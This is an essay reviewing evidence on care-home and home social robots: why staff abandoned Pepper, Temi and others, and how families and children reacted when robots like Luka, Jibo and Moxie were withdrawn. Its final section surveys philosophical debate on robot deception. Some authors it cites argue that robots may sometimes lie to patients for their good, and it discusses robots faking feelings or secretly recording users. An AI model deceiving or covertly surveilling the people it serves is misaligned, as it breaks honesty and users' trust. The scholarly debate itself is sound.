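The number of care homes using a robot at one time is poor evidence that they will still be using it a year later, and so is one resident's delight after one session. In 2018, the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* reported that about 500 Japanese care homes were using Pepper. It quoted an 84-year-old woman who had just finished an exercise session with Pepper and called such robots "wonderful". It also mentioned high costs and doubts about how useful the robots would be. That same year, 85% of Japanese businesses did not renew their Pepper leases, according to figures from Wright's book cited on Tech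 Won't Save Us. The figure covers all kinds of businesses, so it does not show how many of the 500 homes gave Pepper up.

European studies describe more varied outcomes. Staff at Danish care facilities rejected Telenoid, a Japanese robot that a person operates remotely, because it took extra time. Another ethnographer spent two years following Silbot, a South Korean social robot, in Danish elder care. Its developers could not control how people used it, and users worked out its purpose and social role through use. A robot may therefore stay in a care home long after staff have stopped using it for its original purpose, and a survey that records only whether the home still has the robot would miss the change.

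*A Long-Term Autonomous Robot at a Care Hospital* (Hebesberger, Koertner and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot designed to work by itself for long periods at a Vienna care hospital for older people with dementia and several serious illnesses. The study combined 12 hours of observation with ten interviews and 70 staff questionnaires. Staff and patients found the robot interesting, and it became part of daily routines. But staff did not want to share their workspace with it, and they saw robots in elder care as inevitable. Staff may therefore keep using a robot out of resignation rather than approval.

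### How staff supply a robot's autonomy

A robot that worked by itself would spare staff many of these chores. In 2023, a nursing home near Barcelona tested Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen that is supposed to find its own way around and talk to people. In *Placing a Robot* (2026), Ramirez-Nethersole and two colleagues describe the first seven weeks. Thirty women from the more independent sections of the home took part. Ramirez-Nethersole was there about two days a week and often had to help with the robot.

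Two engineers spent most of an afternoon mapping the dining hall and marking where Temi could go. The tables and chairs then had to stay in place, because even small changes could confuse it. The engineers returned only twice. One care worker did most of the remaining work. She fixed faults, persuaded residents to talk to Temi, rephrased their questions and typed some of its dialogue from a distance while they listened. When she was busy, Temi did nothing for long periods.

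One morning she switched the robot on and left the room to see what would happen. Within minutes, a colleague called her on a walkie-talkie and asked her to turn it off because it "had gone mad". It was following someone around and ignoring commands.

The care worker was doing a hidden operator's job on top of her own. Temi was therefore using up staff time, though a visitor who saw it chatting with a resident might have thought it was saving time.

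Temi also got in the way of the weekly music session. The organiser usually held residents' hands, moved them to the rhythm and ended by asking everyone to join hands. She now had to stand beside the robot to operate it, so she could no longer hold anyone's hand. The home took the robot out of the session.

Temi was no better at conversation. It had scripted reminders, news and weather forecasts, but residents asked it when they could go home, or told it they cared about it. It almost never had an answer, and sometimes treated small talk as a request for medical or emergency help. One resident said it "doesn't have time for chit-chat". By the end, Temi was switched off at the back of the room most of the time.

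The study covers one robot in one home, and it stopped after seven weeks, though the project was planned to last a year. Temi seemed less out of place when residents used it for video calls with their families, which suggests what might have worked. The calls were a new activity, so they didn't interrupt anything that staff and residents already did together.

### Teachers have had less chance to decide

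There is much less evidence about teachers. In most of the school studies described earlier, researchers brought the robot, kept it working and took it away on a planned date, so the teacher never had to decide whether it was worth keeping. Months of use in a school may therefore show only that the school was willing to host a research project.

The studies suggest how much work a teacher would have to take on. The American pupils who tolerated Pepper's faults were studying robots, so they could treat each fault as an exercise. In a French or mathematics lesson, the same faults would have taken time from the subject.

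Most of the tutoring robots also worked with one child at a time. If such a robot stops working during a normal lesson, the teacher has to choose between helping that child and teaching the rest of the class. Care workers face a similar choice when Pepper needs restarting in front of a room of residents. Teachers would probably give up robots for similar reasons, but so far this is mostly an inference from care homes.

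### Evidence that staff do keep some robots

Staff do not always turn against a robot that residents love. Paro stayed in use for three years at the Japanese facility where its developers studied it, and the care homes in Cornwall made heavy use of their cheaper robot pets. Each Cornish home had more than one pet, so one resident's devotion to a robot cat did not necessarily leave the others without a pet. At Sakura, by contrast, staff treated long use by one person as a problem to manage.

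Sakura's staff were not hostile to technology. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners. Wright's explanation is that the vacuum cleaners did a job care workers did not want to do. The home in Yokohama that gave up Pepper and the exoskeletons was pleased with its wireless headsets, which needed little training and let staff talk to each other hands-free.

But staff may not use a robot even when it takes over a task they don't want. A home in Kyoto that Vogt and König visited had also bought cleaning robots, and its staff were reluctant to use them. The director blamed the age of the staff. Vogt and König had a simpler explanation, because the robots they saw seemed likely to trip residents and did not clean very thoroughly.

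The best statistical evidence in favour of robots comes from *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), in which the economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka compared Japanese nursing homes. They used regional differences in subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. They found that adopting robots increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff.

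This finding is partly compatible with Wright's, since a home whose robots create extra tasks may well need more staff. The better retention is harder to reconcile with the idea that robots generally make care work worse. But in this research, as in Japanese policy, "robots" include bed sensors and lifting equipment. A sensor that alerts night staff when someone gets out of bed doesn't have to be moved around or introduced to residents, so its success would be weak evidence about Pepper.

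Vogt and König report that in a 2018 survey by the recruitment service Helpman Japan, 52.3% of care workers with robots or information technology at work were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 45.6% of those without. This survey has a similar limitation, because the difference may be due to the technology or to better-funded employers being able to afford both new equipment and better conditions.

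### How many Japanese homes have robots

The definition of a robot also explains why adoption figures vary so widely.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers, 2018 | Robotic devices at their workplace | 57.7% |
| Over 9,000 elder-care facilities, 2019 | Any care robot | About 10% |
| 1,386 care providers in Fukuoka, late 2025 | Care robots, fully or partly introduced | 27.6% |
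| The same providers | Care robots or information technology | 73.8% |

The first figure comes from the Helpman Japan survey, in which monitoring and bathing equipment were the most common devices. The second comes from Wright's book. Marshall adds that in the few homes with robots, fewer than half the care staff found them useful.

The most recent figures are from Fukuoka Prefecture's October and November 2025 survey on the introduction of care robots and ICT. It found that 58.2% of the providers had no care robots and were not considering any. Only 57 providers, about 4% of those that answered, had a robot for lifting or transferring people, the job Hug was built for. Just 16.9% of the prefecture's providers responded, and those with technology to report may have been more likely to respond.

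The national government wants adoption to grow much faster. A Cabinet Secretariat plan aims to raise the share of providers with information technology, care robots or similar equipment from 29% in 2023 to 50% in 2026 and 90% in 2029. A home could count towards these targets just by buying tablets for its records. Neither the targets nor the surveys measure how often anyone uses the equipment, so an unused Pepper robot could still count as adoption.

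Homes have been slow to adopt robots even though many are short of staff. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's 2026 slides on care technology policy, Japan had 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and will need an estimated 2.4 million in 2026 and 2.72 million by 2040. In a survey of 935 nursing homes by the Welfare And Medical Service Agency (2026), 64% were short of staff, down from 69% a year earlier, but the average shortfall had grown from 3.6 workers to 5.5. The homes with the largest shortfalls would gain the most from a machine that saves labour, but they also have the least time to spend on machines that may not help.

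### Old machines or care work itself?

Some of these problems belong to the machines of the time, and better engineering could remove them. Others come from the way care works.

| Reason for giving up | Where it appeared | Could a better machine solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few or unsuitable replies | Temi | Largely |
| Crashes, poor connection, weak voice | Pepper | Yes |
| Too bulky, or too slow to put on | Hug, exoskeletons | Partly |
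| Fetching, explaining, cleaning and storing | All three robots at Sakura | Partly |
| Loss of touch and talk during care | Hug, Temi's music session | Only if it does a different job |
| Worry that a resident is too attached | Paro | No, and a more engaging robot could make it worse |
| Cost competes with wages | Sakura | Only if it becomes cheap or saves paid time |

Paro is the best evidence that hardware was not the whole problem. It worked roughly as intended, it needed little preparation, and people liked it. Sakura's staff still ended up guarding it and putting it out of reach, because they were responsible for what happened to the residents who used it. They would still have had that responsibility if the robot had talked better.

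Hug is harder to classify, because staff found it both slow and distasteful, and nobody at Sakura tried a faster version. The neglected slings suggest that speed alone would not have persuaded staff to use it. Attitudes to lifting can change, however, and staff who already use hoists might be less quick to call Hug "disrespectful".

The developers' way of working made both kinds of problem worse. During his three months with the engineers, Wright knew of only one time when they visited a care home and met the people who were supposed to use the robots. They tended to divide care into separate actions, such as moving a body or speaking a sentence, and look for a machine to perform each one. At Sakura, lifting someone and chatting with them were part of the same activity, so a robot that took over the lifting also removed much of the occasion for talking. Developers who saw these as separate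 tasks would expect the chatting to continue unchanged.

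## Attachment to robots and what happened when they were withdrawn

The woman at Sakura who refused to eat or sleep without Paro was plainly attached to it. But researchers and journalists also speak of attachment when a resident smiles at a robot, or when a family keeps an old one on a shelf. The word covers at least three things. *Fondness during use* means enjoying the robot's company and speaking of it warmly. *Caretaking* means charging it, protecting it or tucking it in for its own sake, and not just to keep using it. *Distress at loss* means being upset when the robot breaks, or when someone takes it away or shuts it down. A person can show one of these without the others, and only distress at loss shows directly how a withdrawal harms them.

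| Study | Fondness during use | Caretaking | Distress at loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karotz rabbits, Dutch homes | Interviews | – | Only predicted, by people who said they would miss it |
| QRIO, toddlers | Hugs and touches on video | Children put a blanket over it | – |
| Paro, its developers' study | Comments by staff and residents | One woman treated it like a grandchild | She said she had been lonely without it |
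| Paro, Australian trial | Looking, talking and pleasure on video | – | A few residents were angry, some because someone took it away |
| Paro, Sakura | Observation | One woman put it to bed | She refused food and sleep without it |

The evidence in the last column comes from only a few people. Staff at Sakura noticed serious distress while working, but nobody had set out to measure it. The anger in the Australian trial may not have reflected much attachment to the robot, since someone who has held a robot seal for 15 minutes might be just as angry if a visitor took away a magazine.

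### A reading robot four years later

Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, went back to Toronto-area families who had taken part in a 2021 study of Luka, a reading robot they had recently bought. Luka is about 24 centimetres tall and sits on a table. It recognises picture books through a camera and reads aloud as the child turns the pages. The children were 3 to 6 years old during the first study and 7 to 10 in 2025, when the researchers interviewed 19 of the 20 families again. The remaining family had moved abroad.

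Eighteen of the 19 families still had the robot, Luka, although the children no longer needed its lessons. The families estimated that use had dropped sharply after the first year and settled at a low level by the third and fourth years. Some still used Luka for music or for stories with a younger child, and most kept it where people could see it.

Twelve families spoke of the robot with affection or concern for its wellbeing. Eight children said it was like a friend or part of the family. Ten suggested that it had feelings or got lonely if they left it switched off too long, though usually with a sheepish laugh. A nine-year-old who compared the robot, Luka, to a little brother said, "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone."

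Many parents also took care of the robot, keeping it charged because they disliked the idea of its battery running out. One compared charging it to watering a plant. In one home the battery did run out, and a nine-year-old boy cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" He calmed down when his parents plugged the robot in and it restarted. This brief loss was the closest the study came to observing distress at losing a robot.

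Attachment seems to have outlasted use because the robot acquired other roles. Eleven families valued it as a reminder of the child's early years, much like a baby book or a favourite blanket. One eight-year-old reversed the original roles and became Luka's teacher. The robots were also easy to keep, since none had broken down completely and their basic functions didn't need the company's servers, so they kept working after software updates stopped. Feelings about the robot also outlasted play in the Cozmo panel, where anthropomorphism declined only slightly while use fell fast.

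But keeping a robot does not necessarily show attachment to it. At least six of the 18 families who kept Luka were not among the 12 who spoke of it affectionately. One parent said throwing it out would feel wrong, "like throwing away a gift", but not because the family thought it was alive. People keep many things they no longer use, and Zhao and McEwen had no comparison group to show whether the same families would have kept an outgrown tablet or a stuffed owl.

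The sample also favours attachment, since these parents had paid for a robot and volunteered for a study of it, and so were probably keener than most. The interviewers asked whether the robot represented "something important", which prompts people to think of something. Nobody recorded the families' experiences during the four years, and Zhao and McEwen caution that the families' story of novelty turning into routine and then nostalgia depends on memory.

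The family that gave its robot away did so calmly. They moved to a smaller flat in 2023, the daughter had stopped using Luka by the age of seven, and she agreed that a younger cousin could have it. Her mother thought she had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. Zhao and McEwen treat this family as a contrast that explains the other cases. But they also attribute to it a handmade name plaque above the robot and the remark that it symbolised how much the daughter had grown, which somewhat weakens the contrast. The paper may have given the wrong family number for these details, or people may be able to part peacefully with a robot that meant something to them.

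### Bonds and dislike in care homes

Care-home residents seldom decide whether to keep a robot, so researchers have mostly studied how they respond while it is there. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) covers 19 studies of robot pets, 15 of which used Paro. In most studies, residents had sessions of 10 to 40 minutes, two or three times a week, for four weeks to four months.

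Residents and staff said that the robot pets eased loneliness and depression and improved quality of life, but when Abbott and colleagues pooled the trials, they found no statistically significant improvement in any of the three. The interviews and trials may differ because a few residents benefited greatly, which would stand out in interviews without changing the average much, or because enthusiasts had more to tell interviewers.

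Abbott and colleagues found that some residents chose not to engage with the robots, and that some older people, relatives and nursing staff disliked them. Reactions depended on people's personal histories and on which robot they met. The Australian trial recorded both warm and angry reactions to Paro because researchers filmed every resident with the seal, not only those who liked it. A care home that introduces a robot pet should expect both kinds of reaction.

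Abbott and colleagues could not tell whether the novelty wears off or the relationships deepen. News reports can overstate how settled this is. The Source (2025) described residents "already forming deep bonds" with two cuddly robots called Lovots, which had visited 15 care homes and centres in and around Vancouver. Its evidence was that most people were excited to play with them, which shows only fondness during use. Lillian Hung, who leads the research, said residents found the robots like a cat they did not have to feed or clean up after. Having nothing to take care of was part of the appeal for these residents, whereas families became attached to Luka partly by caring for it.

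If those two Lovots were used at all 15 sites, they must have been removed from most of them. Researchers could have learned more about attachment by checking whether anyone was upset in the week after each removal than by observing another week of play.

### The ends of AIBO and Jibo

Sony stopped making its original AIBO robot dogs in 2006 and later ended support for them. The dogs still worked, but an owner whose dog broke might be unable to get it repaired. Zhao and McEwen write that some owners were so attached to their dogs that they held funerals for them, and cite a 2018 National Geographic article about a Buddhist service for the dogs in Japan.

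A funeral shows that people cared how a robot's existence ended, but it is less clear evidence of grief, because some of the mourning may follow custom. A family of Japanese heritage in the Luka study connected its care for the robot with a tradition of respecting objects, citing the AIBO funerals as an example. Businesses have also adopted the language of illness and death. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises research by Kamino and colleagues in which robot owners spoke of "treatment" and "hospitalization" instead of repairs. Companies sent these owners updates on a robot's progress and offered funeral services for robots that could not be repaired.

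Jibo was a home robot about a foot tall, with a round screen for a face, that danced and played word games. In 2019, its owners faced losing the servers it depended on because its maker's business had collapsed. WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’* describes Christal White, a Texan who had lived with a Jibo for more than two years. It had begun to annoy her by interrupting conference calls, and she and her husband were thinking of moving it to an empty guest room. Then Jibo announced that its servers would shut down. "My heart broke," White said. She compared Jibo to a husband's annoying dog that you realise you had loved all along.

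Anyone who had checked White's usage log or surveyed her satisfaction the week before the news would probably have expected her to give up her robot soon. White says the news revealed a fondness she hadn't noticed. It might also have created that fondness, since people often feel differently about things they are about to lose. Either way, a manufacturer cannot assume that only its happiest customers will be upset when it withdraws a robot.

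People readily say that a robot has died, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that they were attached to it. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm, controlled by a hidden operator, leaned in as if interested. After about two minutes, the students switched it off. For half of them, all its motors cut out at once, as usually happens, and most of this group described the robot as having died. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before its motors stopped, and most said it had gone to sleep. Two minutes is too short to form much of a bond with a mechanical arm, and the students' descriptions depended on how it moved at the end. Those who saw it fold up also rated it more likeable and intelligent.

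Oberlender and Erel also describe a study by Carter and colleagues of Twitter messages about the ends of Jibo, another home robot called Kuri, and NASA's Mars rover Opportunity. People often addressed the robots as "you" and wrote about them much as they wrote about dead celebrities, though nobody had lived with Opportunity. In a forum discussion of Jibo, *I want to say I've really enjoyed our time together* (2019), one commenter mourned Google Reader, a discontinued website-reading service with no face or voice. Such messages may be sincere, but they are not good evidence that the writer depended on a robot.

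### The closure of Moxie's maker

Moxie was a robot that the American company Embodied sold as a companion to help children practise social skills such as taking turns and making eye contact. When it launched in 2020, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* warned that several makers of home robots had already shut down, and that any new one needed a better long-term business plan than making a robot into a "best friend". According to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, Moxie cost $799 and held open-ended conversations using a large language model that ran on remote servers.

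In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie would stop working within days. heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that the company blamed the closure on a prospective backer withdrawing at short notice. AppleInsider adds that refunds, warranties and repairs would end, and that parents paying in instalments still owed the rest. Embodied said there was a slim chance that another company would take over the servers.

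Parents had to tell their children. Embodied gave them a letter in the name of the "Global Robotics Lab", which the company told Aftermath would "help guide this conversation in an age-appropriate way". Aftermath found videos of children and adults crying and asking Moxie what was going to happen. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026), an extract from Sara Harrison's reporting for MIT Technology Review, quotes one child wailing, "I don't want her to leave." One parent described an autistic child as "devastated", and another hoped Embodied would give families a couple of days to say goodbye.

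*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examined Embodied's public messages and its customers' online reactions. It concluded that the company had missed opportunities to prepare people for the robot's last conversations. Without a planned farewell, parents had to comfort their child, explain the closure and deal with the technical problems. A letter helped with only one of these tasks. Some of the parents had bought Moxie because their child found social situations hard.

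The OpenMoxie project could keep Moxie's basic functions going by running the necessary software at home. But *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that it required considerable programming skill, came at the last minute and lacked support, and judges that these barriers excluded most families. For those families, Moxie became an expensive doll. Luka's owners lost only software updates when support ended, although one family still felt that their robot had been "cut off".

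Embodied could have reduced the harm by making different decisions years earlier. Yang and colleagues showed videos of the shutdown to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. They most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. Many suggested that the robot should have been able to do simple things offline, or that developers should have released a final update to make this possible. Participants split almost evenly on whether Moxie's service should have to continue after a closure. Opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, and some thought the attachment itself was unhealthy.

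Cost is a strong argument against keeping the full service running forever, since someone has to pay for the computing behind every conversation. It is a much weaker argument against a basic offline mode, which the company could build while it still has money. A Moxie that could only play recorded stories would still have disappointed a child used to talking with it, but the child would not have lost everything in one day.

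### Endings that nobody films

The videos show that some children were extremely upset, and the company's messages show how little time and help families had. Neither shows how many children reacted this way, or for how long. Yang and colleagues searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram for posts about the shutdown and got 280 results, but only 11 separate videos were directly about it. For their survey, they chose four that showed children in distress, so participants were judging the worst reactions the researchers had found.

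Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Even if the number was only 20,000, eleven videos amount to about one for every 1,800 families. The share of children who cried was surely much higher, because most parents would not post a video of it. But viral videos would not show the children who didn't mind losing the robot, or the families who had stopped using it long before, and the Cozmo study suggests there could have been many such families.

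News reports also end too early to show how long the distress lasts. A child who sobs on the day of the announcement may forget the robot within days or still miss it months later, and these would be very different harms. To find out, researchers would have to follow all the owners of a robot through its shutdown, including those who no longer used it, and compare them with children who had lost another treasured toy. Yang and colleagues recommend interviewing affected families, but they surveyed other adults, partly to avoid hurting grieving children.

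Robovie's departure from its Japanese classroom was less dramatic. The teacher gave the class nearly two weeks' notice, which may have helped, but children who had shared a robot also had less to lose than a child with a Moxie in the bedroom.

### How attached should a robot make people?

Researchers disagree about how designers should respond to this evidence. Zhao and McEwen suggest that designers could strengthen long-term attachment, for example by making a robot ask for charging as a pet asks for food. They add that such attachment has a downside if the robot cannot last, and suggest letting owners transfer its personality to a new machine. Julie Robillard, a Canadian researcher quoted in UBC Magazine, wants robots to have enough emotional appeal that people engage with them, but not so much that people feel they can't live without them. She says "it's not the end of the world" if the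 robot breaks or the company stops supporting it.

Robillard's approach seems the safer default for a product that depends on a young company's servers, while Zhao and McEwen's suits a sturdy robot that works offline. Neither approach has been tested by comparing people who lost a robot designed to be less lovable with people who lost a more lovable one.

Some designers try to limit contact. WHYY reports that RoboKind, which makes a robot called Milo for autistic children, recommends three to five 30-minute sessions a week, partly out of concern that the children could get too attached. Others would build in an ending. Pataranutaporn (2026), writing about AI companions more generally, proposes a companion in the form of a cloud whose life cycle is clear from the start. Knowing about the ending in advance would at least spare families the surprise, though a child might spend the last month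 dreading it.

When a robot stores memories of its owner, the owner can lose those memories and still have a robot. This happened on a small scale in the 18-month home study, when a replacement robot restarted its count of days. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) recommends that anyone retiring such a robot delete or archive what it has stored about its user, and support people who have become attached. These duties can conflict, because erasing the data best protects the owner's privacy, but the owner may want to keep it.

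### When the owner dies first

A care-home robot will often outlast its owner, and somebody must then decide who gets it and what happens to everything the owner told it. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people in Canada what they would want. "We don't know the answers," Xie said. These questions are becoming more pressing as some American states help pay for companion robots through public health programmes.

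Relatives might want the robot as a keepsake, as the Toronto families wanted Luka. Luka read picture books, but a companion that someone has talked to every evening for three years may hold complaints about those same relatives, medical details or confidences about other residents. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) gives an appealing example of what could be worth inheriting from a voice-based companion that helps older people record memories. A new parent asks through the device what becoming a parent was like, and the older person answers with a voice message or photographs. The older person chooses what to share in that exchange, but anything else a companion has recorded needs a separate decision. Ideally its owner makes that decision while they still can, which for people with dementia may mean asking them before the robot arrives.

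## Whether lifelike robots deceive the people they serve

A child who cries when a robot shuts down may know that it is a machine. But many social robots behave in ways that suggest something untrue, such as whimpering like an animal or saying that they are pleased to see someone. Philosophers disagree about whether this is deception, and whether it still matters when it makes a lonely person happier.

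### The case against false comfort

Sony's advertising called its robot dog AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, quotes this claim and argues that it is wrong to offer such robots to lonely older people as companions. His argument has five steps:

1. Robot pets feel nothing. They only imitate animals that do.
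2. People get the most important benefits of a pet's company only if they believe, perhaps without realising it, that the pet has feelings and returns their affection.
3. Happiness that comes from this mistake adds nothing to a person's life.
4. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately.
5. Anyone who makes or gives a robot pet, intending or foreseeing that its owner will make this mistake, therefore does wrong.

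Sparrow does not think AIBO's owners consciously believe it is a living dog. But if they sincerely say they love it as they would love a real dog, he infers that they must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. This makes the second step hard to test, because he can treat any sincere report of affection as evidence of such a belief.

Sparrow bases the third step on a thought experiment in which a family connects a bedridden grandparent to a virtual-reality machine. She is delighted by the parties and ski trips it simulates, but she is actually lying in a drab nursing-home room with little company. Sparrow expects few people to find this an acceptable answer to her loneliness, even if she agreed to it.

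He calls the duty to see the world accurately a weak one, accepts that some self-deception does people good, and thinks an owner who loves a robot is foolish rather than unethical. He mainly blames the people who design robots to mislead their owners. He does not object to robot pets as entertainment. He thinks giving one to an elderly relative is like giving her a television or a spinning top, unless the giver hopes or foresees that she will treat it as a real pet.

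*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006), which he wrote four years later with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, gives a stronger reason for discounting false comfort. Most people want real friendship and love, not merely the belief that they have them. A robot that makes a lonely man feel loved leaves his wish unfulfilled, and he no longer realizes it. The Sparrows add that deceiving people for their own happiness still treats them as objects to manipulate.

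Sparrow and Sparrow accept that someone could enjoy a robot without being mistaken about what it is. They compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window, and doubt that it would improve anyone's life much or for long. They seem to dismiss robot pets too quickly. Stroking something soft may calm a person whatever she believes about it, and in the Australian trial even the switched-off seal did about as well as Paro on mood. Their argument is strongest against robots that offer love or friendship.

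### Deception that nobody intended

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who have written about robots for both children and older people, object to less. In a 2010 article on robot nannies, quoted in Coeckelbergh's *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (2017), they point out that a puppeteer also creates an illusion and harms nobody. They think deception becomes harmful when it lures a child into a false relationship with a robot, or when it leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do. Such a parent might leave the robot in charge of a toddler.

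The Sharkeys worry at least as much about older people being isolated as about their being deceived. They warn that automated care could become "a factory for the elderly". This could happen without any deception, since residents could understand exactly what the robots were and still have nobody to talk to.

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), the Sharkeys argue that deception depends on the false belief of the person deceived and does not require an intention to deceive. A designer might give a robot large eyes only to make it appealing, and a resident might still conclude that it was watching over her. Manufacturers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying they never meant anyone to believe that.

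This definition is broad enough to cover Roomba vacuum cleaners, since people have attributed feelings to them even though nobody designed them to seem alive. It would be odd to treat that as a serious wrong, and the Sharkeys avoid doing so by condemning only harmful deception. Most of the disagreement is then about what counts as harm. Sparrow and Sparrow think a false belief about being loved is a harm in itself.

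### Permissible lies and shared performances

In *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), Andreas Matthias argues that a robot may mislead a patient if the deception meets four criteria, which are based on how it affects the patient's trust and autonomy. He thinks that in some cases the robot should mislead the patient.

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* describes the similar view of Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who think robots should sometimes deceive people for a greater good. In their everyday example, a friend asks what you thought of their poem and you reply, "you must have put a lot of work into it", which spares the friend's feelings without quite answering.

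Sparrow and Sparrow could accept that white lies are sometimes justified and still reject most companion robots, because if false comfort does not benefit people, no greater good justifies the deception. Their main disagreement with defenders of kind lies is therefore whether feeling loved has any value for a person whom nobody loves.

Mark Coeckelbergh doubts that "deception" is the right word. He begins with the software designer Bruce Tognazzini, who compared computer interfaces to stage magic. An audience enjoys seeing a magician defy the laws of nature, but outside the theatre the magician does not claim to be supernatural. By this standard, a company may sell a robot that acts happy if it makes clear that the robot is a machine, but it may not promise "real emotions", as Sony did.

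Coeckelbergh finds this attractive but goes further. He argues that users help create the performance, as a child does when playing Pokémon Go in the street, and don't experience it as an illusion set against reality. He would ask whether the performance is good for the people taking part, rather than whether the robot's emotion is real. He suspects that machines make poor friends and lovers even by this standard.

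Coeckelbergh's account fits the Toronto families who kept Luka charged and joked sheepishly about its feelings, because they knowingly joined in the performance. It fits less well when someone does not know that there is a performance. Coeckelbergh wants designers and users to share responsibility, but a resident with advanced dementia can't take on her share. He asks whether it is good to involve people with limited cognitive abilities in a performance of care by robots, but his theory does not settle the question.

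Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, replies to Sparrow more directly. He denies that bonds with robot pets involve sentimentality, and draws on philosophical work about why people feel for fictional characters. A reader can cry over a character's death without believing anyone has died. If affection for a robot works the same way, it does not require a subconscious mistake. The comparison is limited because robot pets, unlike novels, can turn towards people and whimper.

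### What "I missed you" could misrepresent

John Danaher thinks the debate conflates different kinds of deception. He defines robotic deception as using a signal in a way that violates the usual expectations about it, to serve some further purpose of the robot or of somebody behind it. He sorts deceptions by what the signal misrepresents.

Suppose a care-home robot says "I missed you" to a resident who has just returned from hospital.

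| Type of deception | What the robot misrepresents | How it could happen here |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Something in the outside world | It adds that nobody asked after her, although her daughter rang every day |
| Superficial state | A feeling or ability that it lacks | It says the sentence to everyone who has been away for a day, and nothing in it corresponds to missing anyone |
| Hidden state | A feeling or ability that it has but conceals | It uses the sentence to start a conversation, which it secretly records for the manufacturer |

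Danaher thinks the rules against misrepresenting the outside world should be the same for robots as for people. If a nurse should not tell a resident that nobody rang when someone did, neither should a robot.

Danaher argues that a robot's pretended feelings usually do not count as deception, because nobody can look directly into another mind. A woman judges whether her partner loves her by what he says and does, and Danaher thinks people should judge robots in the same way. In his view, if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to treat its care as genuine. He calls this *ethical behaviourism*. It is a claim about what evidence people should rely on, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are.

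The behaviour has to be complete and consistent, however. A robot that says "I missed you" and then greets a delivery driver in the same words gives poor evidence that it missed anyone. Robovie told children that it disliked the cold, but nothing else it did suggested that it felt cold. If the robot is scripted, a programmer can also find the rule that triggers the sentence, which explains the behaviour without assuming any feeling. Danaher's theory therefore does little to defend the robots that care homes have actually used. He and Sparrow would disagree much more about a machine whose apparent affection held up over years of varied contact.

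Danaher criticizes hidden abilities most strongly. His example, taken from Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that appears to look away politely while a concealed camera keeps recording. He calls this betrayal because a robot sold as a companion invites the loyalty and trust that people expect from friends. He also suggests asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve. That question is useful even to people who think friendship with a robot is impossible, since they can still object to a company using a friendly robot to collect information.

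AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study in which Andres Rosero of George Mason University and colleagues tested reactions to all three types. Each of the 498 participants judged one imaginary case. In one, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will soon be home. In another, a cleaning robot films a visitor without her knowledge. In the third, a shop robot falsely complains of pain while moving furniture, and a person arranges for someone else to take over.

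People disapproved most of the secret filming. They were most accepting of the lie to the woman with Alzheimer's, often because they thought it spared her pain. They also regarded the false complaint of pain as deceptive, which fits poorly with Danaher's view that pretended feelings usually aren't deceptive. But the cases differed not only in the type of deception but also in who benefited and what was at stake. People might have been more forgiving if the shop robot had pretended to be cheerful instead.

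### What people believe about Pepper

Sparrow's argument depends partly on what people think robots are. Between 2021 and 2023, a Swiss team interviewed 45 older people (average age 87), 31 family caregivers and 40 professional caregivers about Pepper and other technologies. The interviewers showed participants a video of Pepper and asked, among other things, what they would think if the robot spoke like a member of their family.

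*Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* (Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 116 interviews. Hardly anyone seems to have been at risk of mistaking Pepper for a person. Participants called it cold and artificial, and one older person said, "For me it's a piece of furniture". *Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) draws on 67 of the same interviews. One professional caregiver said that Pepper "has no feeling, nothing", and another thought that a machine could never build a relationship.

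These participants agreed with Sparrow's first step, that robots feel nothing. They rejected Pepper as a companion because its emotions would not be real, which suggests that many people also share his values. But their answers are weak evidence about what happens once somebody owns a robot, since some of the Dutch Karotz users came to acknowledge a relationship they had ruled out beforehand.

People can become fond of a robot without changing their minds about what it is. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an AIBO owner, Boutchia, who turned down $850 for her robot, Lila, because she felt guilty about selling it. "Intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings," she said, but she still felt protective. The nine-year-old who would have been sad to lose Luka also knew it was a robot. Sparrow could say that both held a false belief subconsciously.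 Rodogno's explanation is simpler because it relies on what they said about their own beliefs.

Some participants saw an advantage in a robot having no mind. One older woman told the Swiss interviewers that she would rather have a robot wash her than be seen naked by a series of different caregivers. Pepper can't wash anyone, so her preference was hypothetical, but the benefit would depend on a true belief, that the robot does not judge her. Sparrow's claim that the most important benefits require people to be mistaken about the robot may therefore be right about affection but not about dignity.

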